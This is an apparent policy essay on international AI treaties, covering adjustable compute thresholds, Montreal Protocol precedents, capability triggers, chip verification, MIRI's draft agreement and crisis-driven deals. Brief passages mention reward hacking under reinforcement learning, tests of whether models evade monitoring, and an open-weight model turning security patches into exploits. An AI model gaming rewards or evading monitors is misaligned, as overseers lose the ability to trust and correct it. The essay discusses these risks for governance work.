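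Rules are harder to write for smaller training runs because far more organisations can rent enough chips for them. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a developer would need about 37,000 of Nvidia's H100s, which are about three times as fast as A100s, running at a third of their top speed. Performing 6 × 10²⁴ operations in the same time would take about 2,200.

### How the Montreal Protocol kept its limits current

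The Montreal Protocol attracted new members, and its limits also kept up with the science. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The framework convention of March 1985 set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Delegates adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs were causing the loss.

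The first limits were modest. Industrialised countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it to 20% below that level from 1993 and 50% below from 1998. They also had to freeze consumption of three halons, gases used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had ten more years to comply. The protocol could take effect only when at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so it could not start without the main users. It took effect in January 1989.

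The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten limits on listed chemicals quickly. Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. Any member can then propose an adjustment to the limits, at least six months before a meeting. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide. Since the rules changed in the early 1990s, that majority has had to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the industrialised ones. An adjustment normally binds every member six months after the official notice, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

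Members soon used this power to turn the 50% cut in CFC consumption agreed in 1987 into a ban. In London in 1990 they agreed to end consumption by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries.

Adding a new chemical is slower, because it requires an amendment that each state must ratify. Members adopted one in Kigali in 2016 to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and do little harm to ozone but warm the climate. It took effect in 2019, and the US Senate approved it only in 2022. Governments had agreed in advance to let a majority tighten existing limits, but not extend the treaty to new subjects.

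Members tightened their restrictions on trade with outsiders in stages. From 1990 they banned imports of the listed chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they banned exports to them as well. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could escape these measures by proving that it kept to the limits. Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, but decided in 1993 that this was impractical.

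The CFC industry also changed its position. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, had opposed regulation, but in 1986 it accepted the case for international limits and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. It expected to sell substitutes, and it preferred one international rule to stricter American rules that would not bind its foreign competitors. Members of the Montreal Protocol have since ended about 99% of their use of ozone-depleting chemicals. In early 2023 a UN-backed panel expected ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

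Much of this design could work for AI. Members could require licences for training runs above an adjustable threshold and deny advanced chips and cloud services to states that stayed out. The rule on products would probably not work, because a customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but cannot tell which model wrote a piece of software.

AI also lacks some of the conditions that helped the protocol succeed. No government expected a military advantage from CFCs, and companies could sell a replacement. If a country released more CFCs than it should, the damage was gradual and members could still correct it. Even the adjustment procedure would be too slow for AI as it stands. It requires six months' notice of a proposal and another six months before the change takes effect, which is about four times the lag of the best open-weight model.

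### Limits that can change without a new treaty

The rules could be updated faster if the main text set out the general duty and a technical annex held the details. The main text might require governments to license high-risk training, while the annex would set the compute threshold, the list of tests and the security standards. A committee could review the annex every three months and put changes into effect 30 days later.

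Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can change one of its annexes without ratification, but even this can be slow. In November 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents to the list of banned chemicals, 20 months after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. The change took effect the following June. Any single member can delay a proposed change by objecting to it, which sends it to a full conference.

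Legislators may also resist giving a committee so much power. In 2006 a US appeals court held that American courts could not enforce a decision by the Montreal Protocol's members on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, because Congress had not made that decision law. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by having parliaments approve a range in advance. For example, the committee might move the threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, but would need new ratifications to go outside that range.

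Tacit amendment is slower but lets each government opt out. Under this procedure, a change binds every member that does not object by a deadline. Shipping regulators adopted it after years in which amendments to their 1960 safety convention never received the ratifications they needed. Under the 1974 convention that replaced it, most technical changes take effect unless a third of the members, or a group with half the world's merchant tonnage, object. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used the procedure to adopt new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, which took effect in July 2004.

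The weakness is that an important state can object. In July 2025 the United States rejected changes to the International Health Regulations that most other countries accepted. An AI treaty would lose much of its value if the United States or China rejected changes to its rules, so drafters might allow a temporary exemption of, say, 90 days instead of a permanent one. During that time the state would have to explain its objection and propose an alternative.

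### Triggers based on what a model can do

A treaty could also apply its strictest rules to any model that shows a dangerous ability, however little compute the developer used. The difficulty is finding a measurement that rival companies and governments will both trust.

Pachocki proposes common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for example by developing a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks and can greatly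 increase its ability while the loss stays the same.

OpenAI's older models are an example of this. The scores in the table come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, as given in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

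A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. It could also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to earn rewards in ways its developer did not intend. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that developers might also use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods.

Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison works because both companies divide text into the same units and Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's data. thezvi explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that most other developers have neither advantage. Microsoft suggests measuring loss per byte of text instead, which would remove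 the need for shared units, but negotiators would still need test data that no developer had trained on.

Kaplan would combine several measurements, including general tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and the rate at which AI speeds up research. OpenAI already publishes some figures on research speed. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. OpenAI also thinks the law should require laboratories to report such indicators.

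Several capability triggers are harder to game than one, but they need more people to run the tests and give companies more results to dispute. A developer also learns a model's abilities only after at least some training, so these triggers can't prevent that training. The treaty should therefore keep a low compute threshold alongside them. A developer planning a run above the threshold would have to notify its government first, and the test results would decide which stricter duties applied.

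### Expiry dates and duties on suppliers

An expiry date forces governments to reconsider rules they might otherwise leave alone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years from 1970, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension of up to five years, which ran out in February 2026. A short-term AI agreement could lapse the same way if talks on a replacement ran late.

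Drafters can avoid that by choosing whether the old limit stays in force or tightens automatically when members fail to agree. At the illustrative rate, a compute threshold would have to fall by two-thirds every year to keep covering the same capability, from 10²⁶ to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. An automatic schedule needs no meeting, but if it tightened too quickly, it would burden universities and small companies whose models pose little danger. Drafters could let a simple majority of members suspend the next step.

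Duties on suppliers can cover developers that have never registered with a regulator. Chipmakers could record who buys their most advanced products and report large resales. Cloud companies could identify customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power, check who ultimately controls them, and report runs that appear to cross the threshold. This approach relies on the few parts of the industry that a small number of companies still dominate.

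Supplier rules work less well as training runs get smaller. A developer that needs 2,200 chips could divide the work among several providers or use companies registered under different names. Some Chinese developers are also becoming less dependent on American suppliers. Zhipu trained its 744-billion-parameter open-weight model GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. China would therefore need to join the rules, and Huawei would need to have the same duties as Nvidia. Rules could also require companies that sell access to leading models to look for customers who appear to be distilling them, although a determined customer can spread its questions over many accounts.

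### What companies can do on their own

Companies can act sooner than governments, and two have recently slowed some of their work. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days.

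Outsiders cannot confirm the delay because, as Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* notes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. But the commentary accepts that some delay probably took place, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale in October, where a false statement could bring legal penalties.

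Anthropic's training delay probably has little effect on the whole field. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and its competitors are close behind. By Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are only a few months apart, and Chinese models usually trail American ones by no more than six to twelve months, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*. A company that pauses alone mostly gives up part of its lead. A treaty could make the same pause more useful by applying it to every company at once.

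Companies that agree to slow down together take a legal risk that a company slowing down alone mostly avoids. Competition law forbids rival companies from agreeing to limit what they produce. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026, claiming that public support for slower development by the companies' leaders amounted to such an agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not have to wait for an exemption. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded on this issue opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance.

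The suit may fail, but while it continues, company lawyers will probably advise caution about joint limits. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that each laboratory could adopt on its own, which is legally safer but lets any of them drop out. A limit imposed by law would remove most of the legal risk, because companies that obey a regulator are not conspiring with one another. Governments that want early restraint could therefore convene the safety talks themselves, publish the agenda and keep prices and product plans off it.

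### Weights that are already public

No treaty can recall published weights, and anyone with a copy can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. Governments could order websites to take the files down, but users could still pass their copies on.

Open-weight models are already good enough to do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that one such model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Open-weight models also help defenders. When Hugging Face was responding to the attack on its systems, safeguards on closed models blocked its requests, so it used a GLM model instead, @IT reports. This usefulness is one reason restrictions meet resistance. After the White House threatened action against Chinese models in July 2026, 235 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed a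 letter opposing restrictions on open models.

A treaty can still apply to models that developers have not yet released. It could require independent tests before publication and a waiting period between a model's launch as a paid service and the release of its weights. For the largest models already in circulation, governments could place duties on the data centres that run them, since few users own 64 specialised chips. These duties would not cover smaller models, which will become more capable.

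For everything else, governments have to strengthen the targets. Software companies can deliver security fixes faster, and firms that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. Once a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, defenders may have as little as three months to do this work before anyone can download an open-weight model with the same ability. A treaty could make the best use of that time by requiring developers to warn other members as soon as they find such an ability.

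## Building the means of checking before the limits

Governments are unlikely to limit their own AI developers if they cannot tell whether rivals are keeping the same limits. Tools for checking this take years to develop, but that work can begin before there is a treaty. Nuclear experts began working on ways to check a test ban two decades before governments agreed to ban all tests, and they continued after that ban stalled.

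### A monitoring network for a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, according to the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Any one of the nine can keep the treaty out of force, even though 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it (Gungor, 2026, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*).

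The plan for monitoring the nuclear test ban is older than the treaty. Experts had met in Geneva since 1958 to discuss how to detect tests. After a meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), by an Italian member of the Group of Scientific Experts, describes how the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the permanent group on 22 July 1976. The group soon included specialists from the United States, the Soviet Union and both German states. Governments asked it to specify a network of seismic stations, the links between them and the centres that would analyse the data, not to decide whether to ban tests.

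The experts designed two levels of reporting. Each station would send a short summary of every signal, and would send the full recording only if another country asked about a particular event. They chose this arrangement because telex lines could carry little data, but AI developers could use it to protect secrets. The group tested the summaries worldwide in 1984. In 1991 it added full recordings, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them. The Acronym Institute records that when treaty negotiations began in 1994, their mandate required delegates to take the group's work into account. Delegates finished the text in less than three years.

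The signatories then created a commission to build the system before the treaty took effect. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of 321 planned stations, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Seismometers record shocks in the ground, other sensors pick up sound in the sea and air, and filters collect radioactive particles and gases. The United States and China host stations, and China's newest was certified in 2025. Floyd (2026), in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, writes that the network can detect an explosion equal to 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. It has detected every test North Korea has declared. Floyd heads the CTBTO, but the network's record on the North Korean tests is public.

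A dispute in February 2026 showed the limits of this arrangement. National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020* reports that an American official, Christopher Yeaw, accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020, which Beijing denied. The network had recorded two small events 12 seconds apart, but both were far too weak for it to identify the cause. Floyd explained in Swissinfo's *CTBTO confirma que hubo dos detonaciones en 2020 en China* that the treaty provides other ways to settle such disputes, including on-site inspections, but governments can use them only once it is in force. For now the organisation can only rehearse inspections. Governments with a stalled treaty can therefore build instruments in willing states but cannot make a state open a suspicious site to inspectors.

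### What governments could check in AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, says inspectors would have to confirm that developers are using their declared chips as they claim and that nobody is using undeclared chips on a large scale. The table lists the main methods, from least to most intrusive.

| Method | What it shows | What it misses | What it exposes | Readiness |
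|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a government or company admits to owning and training | Anything left out | Plans and the amount of hardware | Usable now |
| Chip registers | Who holds advanced chips, and roughly where | What the chips are doing, and chips that were smuggled or never registered | Customers and stocks | Record-keeping usable now, remote location checks new |
| Monitoring of large data centres | Size, power use and data traffic | Small or hidden sites | Little from outside, patterns of use from inside | Satellites usable now, most devices still research |
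| Inspections | Which chips are present and how they are connected | What happens between visits | Layout, security and hardware | Usable now |
| Evidence about a training run | Whether a declared run happened as described | Runs on unmonitored chips | Code, data and weights, unless protected | Mostly research |

Declarations give inspectors a specific claim to test, though they prove little by themselves. In 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump later revoked the order. A treaty could make a false declaration a violation in itself, which would be easier to prove than a secret plan to build a dangerous model.

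In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, while a developer can spread one training run over many buildings. A newer technique checks a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to servers in known places. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying replies, but cannot make it seem nearer. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracted it could send replies from another machine.

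Governments could try these location checks on exported chips first, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends. That would give them practical experience without a treaty. But Beijing might then see the technique as a tool of American export policy, so a joint trial on chips in both countries would be better preparation for an agreement.

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its buildings and waste heat, but not what its chips are computing. To learn that, inspectors would need devices inside the data centre, such as power meters or taps on the network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way that both sides could trust to record traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checks, but the design is still only an outline.

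Another option is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to anything outside it. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment. A group could still answer users' questions in text, but it could not exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code. Like every check on known chips, this check would miss a secret site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a government could develop better training methods in a small hidden data centre and use them there.

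Inspectors could start visiting data centres now to count chips and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as ready for use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Inspectors could also interview staff, and governments could protect employees who report violations. Baker and colleagues consider these the methods closest to being ready. Success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were.

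The most detailed evidence comes from the training run. A developer could save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors could repeat parts of the training and compare the results. Exact repetition is difficult because large systems are designed for speed at the expense of some consistency, while mathematical proofs that a computation took place still require too much computation for routine use, according to *OVIG* (2026). Its method instead compares gradients, the calculated corrections to a model's weights, and tolerates small numerical differences. Repeating the training also requires the developer's code and data. Both governments would have to trust that the computers used would not leak them, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult.

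Inspectors would then add up the chip time they had verified and work out whether the rest could have been enough for a banned run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips and inspectors account for 95% of their time over 90 days. The remaining 5% is 1.08 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations at a third of top speed. That is far below a cap of 10²⁶ but just over a cap of 10²⁴. A stricter limit therefore needs more exact checks, which are usually more intrusive.

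### MIRI's staged agreement

The most detailed staged design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a full draft in November 2025. Its first article prohibits governments from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They must also stop anyone in their jurisdiction from working towards it. The main limits are numerical:

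| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

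These limits are very strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models. Running at a third of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about 23 days to reach the level that requires approval and more than six years to reach the banned level, so a small laboratory could not cross the upper limit unnoticed. Because better methods steadily reduce the compute a capable model needs, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training.

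Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China would govern through an executive council that decides by consensus, with a technical body to track chips and monitor training. If one party suspected a secret site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. But with only two members on the council, the government under suspicion could veto the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. The draft also expects both powers to use their own intelligence services, but those cannot replace a visit to the site.

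MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet want such an agreement. MIRI's *Summary* describes how they might reach it, as a hypothetical path and not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each starts to track chips and AI research at home, and work begins on methods of verification.
2. Senior officials set up secure channels. The two governments exchange information about their most important AI systems and notify each other before major training runs.
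3. They negotiate limits that each can verify, and test the methods of checking together.
4. They turn the limits into a binding agreement, which other countries join.

Washington and Beijing have already taken a few steps of this kind. Their 2024 promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control resembles the declaration in the first stage, and the incident channel they announced in September 2026 resembles those in the second. Neither has agreed to give notice of training runs. The summary sets no dates or criteria for moving from one stage to the next, so governments could stay at the second stage indefinitely. They could reduce that risk by starting the joint tests of the third stage now, since testing does not limit anyone's training.

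### A treaty that limits training only if a trigger is met

A conditional treaty would ask governments to give up less at first. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes one. Only developers that exceeded a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development only if it found the risks unacceptable.

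A government that considers the danger exaggerated could sign the conditional treaty and expect to lose little, whereas MIRI's agreement would stop its leading developers as soon as it took effect. But the conditional treaty would require more disclosure at the start. Auditors need to examine a model to judge how dangerous it is, while inspectors enforcing a compute limit can learn much of what they need from chips and power meters. China has resisted this kind of access to models and training.

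The trigger is also hard to define. As Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge, evaluations cannot yet certify that a model is safe. A model that scores poorly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that scores well may still be unable to help anyone make a weapon. The treaty's effect would therefore depend on who had the burden of proof. If the institutes had to prove that a frontier model was dangerous, they would rarely order a pause. If developers had to prove that it was safe, few could, and the treaty would work much like a ban.

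Scher and colleagues reject waiting for a trigger because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who uses it as well as those who train new ones. This is a strong argument against a trigger based only on tests of finished models, but it is weaker if audits start early in training and governments can stop a run partway through. Both designs depend on knowing who is doing large training runs, so governments can start on registers and monitoring before they choose between them.

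### Whether the obstacle is political

Critics of this approach argue that better tools will not help, because neither Washington nor Beijing will admit foreign inspectors. The history of nuclear testing supports the critics. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they were observing it, but neither ratified it until 1990. American officials blamed unreliable measurements and said Moscow had probably violated the treaty. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) argues that seismic methods were good enough, and that opponents of a complete ban exaggerated the uncertainties because they wanted to keep testing.

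Part of the uncertainty came from geology, because seismic waves weaken more under Nevada than under Alaska or the Soviet test sites. When American scientists applied their Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, they got an estimate of 300 kilotons. The two governments had agreed to exchange the data needed to correct such errors, but only upon ratification. They did not exchange it until 1988, and in the meantime the lack of data added to the doubts that were delaying ratification.

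The same treaty provides the best evidence for the opposite view. Washington wanted to measure Soviet explosions with Corrtex, which uses a cable buried close to the bomb. Moscow had objected that such close access would allow spying but later dropped the objection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. In August and September 1988, each country set off one nuclear explosion at its own test site while scientists from both measured it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits this work with making ratification possible. The two governments completed ratification on 11 December 1990.

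The experiment gave the Soviet side direct experience of the inspections it had feared, and it made the American complaint about unreliable measurements harder to sustain. It did not create the wish for an agreement, because Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and relations were already improving. If van der Vink and Paine are right, it did not close a serious technical gap either. The comprehensive ban also suggests that better monitoring is not enough to bring a treaty into force. Its monitoring system is far better than the 1974 treaty's was, but after 30 years it still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs.

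For AI, the stronger argument for early work is that it could reduce how much governments have to reveal. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. If the United States and China decided tomorrow to adopt limits, they would have to rely heavily on inspectors inside each other's data centres, which is what both are least willing to accept. Tested devices that check one narrow fact could make the same agreement less intrusive. But most of these tools need years of research, so leaders who wait for an agreement before funding that research would have only the intrusive methods available.

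*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that arms inspectors can compare physical measurements with an agreed standard, but AI has no equivalent for predicting harm. Inspectors might confirm that a training run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations without knowing whether the model was safe. Governments can use verification research as an excuse for delay by demanding ever more precise tools. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty partly guarded against disputes over precision by allowing for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. An AI agreement could likewise state in advance what share of chip time may go unexplained.

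Support for early work is growing inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that national AI institutes develop verification technology together. The institutes' existing network excludes China, so the US and China would also need a joint group, perhaps under their AI dialogue.

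That group could copy the narrow mandate of the 1976 seismic experts and leave the question of limits to political leaders. For its first exercise, it could train a small model from public code and data in one data centre in each country, and have both teams estimate the compute used. Neither side would reveal a commercial model. Each could try to fool the other's instruments. The seismic experts needed eight years to reach their first worldwide trial, but this exercise is much smaller, and the AI group should aim to finish it within a year. It should also publish its failures so that outside researchers can work on them.

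## Using the period after a serious incident

Governments that refuse inspections and limits in ordinary years may accept them after a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues argue in a Chatham House paper that rapid progress on international AI safety may have to wait until a crisis makes inaction worse for governments than cooperation. They do not hope for a crisis, but they advise governments to prepare to act quickly after one, because the opportunity closes once attention shifts, old interests regain influence or another emergency begins.

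A visible disaster draws public attention to a risk that only experts had followed. It also gives leaders a reason to overrule the officials, companies or allies who would normally block a decision. According to Chatham House, a disaster leads to lasting rules only if people see it as a shared threat, someone has recognized authority to act, institutions already exist to carry out decisions, and enough parties still want the rules after the emergency.

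### Three crises with different results

The financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the most cooperation. Banks failed or credit froze across the major economies at about the same time, so finance ministers had similar reasons to act. Economists could explain how losses spread, and central banks used emergency powers they already had. The G20 became the main forum for economic policy, governments turned an existing committee into the stronger Financial Stability Board, and the Basel III rules made banks hold more capital. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

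WannaCry was a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. One researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by buying a domain name. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre worked with companies through informal contacts, and the government later centralised its response to cyberattacks. Much less changed internationally. States became clearer that hospitals should not be attacked, but no international body had authority over the problem or a plan for it.

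COVID-19 did far more harm than the financial crisis and led to less cooperation. Officially, more than 7 million people died, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 million to 36 million. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not enforce its advice. Governments argued about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but its provisions on vaccine access and funding are still missing or non-binding.

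The size of a disaster therefore does not determine whether governments cooperate. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers, the field has trusted experts, and institutions for coordination already exist. They drew these conditions from crises whose outcomes they already knew, so they need to be tested on a later event. The paper came out in March 2026, four months before the first serious AI incidents of that year.

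### What governments could prepare

The paper mainly recommends drafting agreements before anyone needs them. A draft should settle the scope, the main duties and the method of enforcement, and it should be divided into separate modules so that negotiators can use the parts that fit the crisis. Its example is the Kigali amendment to the Montreal Protocol. American officials led the drafting years before the amendment was adopted. No disaster preceded the Kigali meeting, so a finished draft can also help when politics changes for other reasons.

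The modules could include red lines, meaning kinds or levels of AI risk that governments have agreed not to accept. If a developer or government crossed one, the others would follow a set procedure, such as issuing a warning. Officials need to be able to tell quickly whether someone has crossed a red line. They could argue for months about whether an event was a "loss of control", but investigators could establish much sooner whether an AI system had entered a computer network without the network owner's permission.

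National safety institutes would get formal duties in a crisis and the money to carry them out. Laws would define when emergency powers apply, such as the power to demand data from a developer or temporarily restrict a model, and courts would review their use. The institutes' network could also host rapid-response teams. However, developers may share less with an institute that can shut a model down, since they now give institutes access to models largely by voluntary agreement. Governments could reduce this problem by giving the emergency powers to a separate office.

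Back-channels let officials talk during a crisis without public pressure. The best-known example is the hotline between Moscow and Washington, which the two governments set up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. An AI back-channel would also have to involve companies, because they hold most of the information about what their systems have done. Since China is outside the network of institutes, warnings to Beijing would need a separate route.

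### Narrow deals made under pressure

Leicht expects many small agreements rather than one great opportunity. A government might want a deal because criminals were misusing AI on a large scale, because a dangerous system was about to spread to hostile groups, or because an arms race had become too expensive. Leaders would settle the terms at hurried summits with hastily assembled advisers. He therefore recommends keeping short proposals "in the drawer" that are written in the language of the ministries that would use them and are easy to adopt in part.

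One of his examples, the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, fixed the battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan in a ratio of roughly 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies competed to build them until Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on limits in 1930. Japan resented its lower ratio and gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the treaty expired two years later.

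Leicht considers the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran perhaps the best model, because it dealt with one risk from one country and still won Chinese and Russian support. Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions that September, and Iran declared the deal over in October.

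The naval powers were reacting to years of expense, and governments reached the Iran deal nearly 13 years after the disclosure of a secret enrichment plant, so neither agreement was a quick response to a shock. How the agreements ended is more useful to anyone drafting an AI agreement. If a text limits only the largest training runs, developers may compete through smaller ones, as navies did with cruisers. President Obama never submitted the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty, which made it quicker to conclude but let his successor withdraw simply by announcing it.

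### Five months after Chernobyl

The fastest precedent for a binding treaty comes from nuclear safety. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Soviet leaders made no public announcement for more than two days, by which time a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. The convention on early notification took effect in October because it needed only three states to accept it. The convention on assistance took effect in February 1987.

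Negotiators could work this fast because they started from existing voluntary guidelines. Governments had agreed to nothing stronger after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The guidelines, which the agency published in 1984 and 1985, covered the exchange of information and emergency help. In July 1986 experts from about 60 countries met in Vienna and drafted both conventions in less than four weeks. The Soviet Union, the country at fault, supported the effort. Mikhail Gorbachev had called for an international warning system in May, and in August Soviet scientists explained the accident to foreign colleagues in detail, although they understated the reactor's design faults.

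The conventions created a few practical duties:

- A government must immediately tell the countries that an accident may affect what happened, when and where, either directly or through the agency.
- It must then supply the information it has on the release, the weather and the likely spread.
- Each member must name a contact point that is available at all times.
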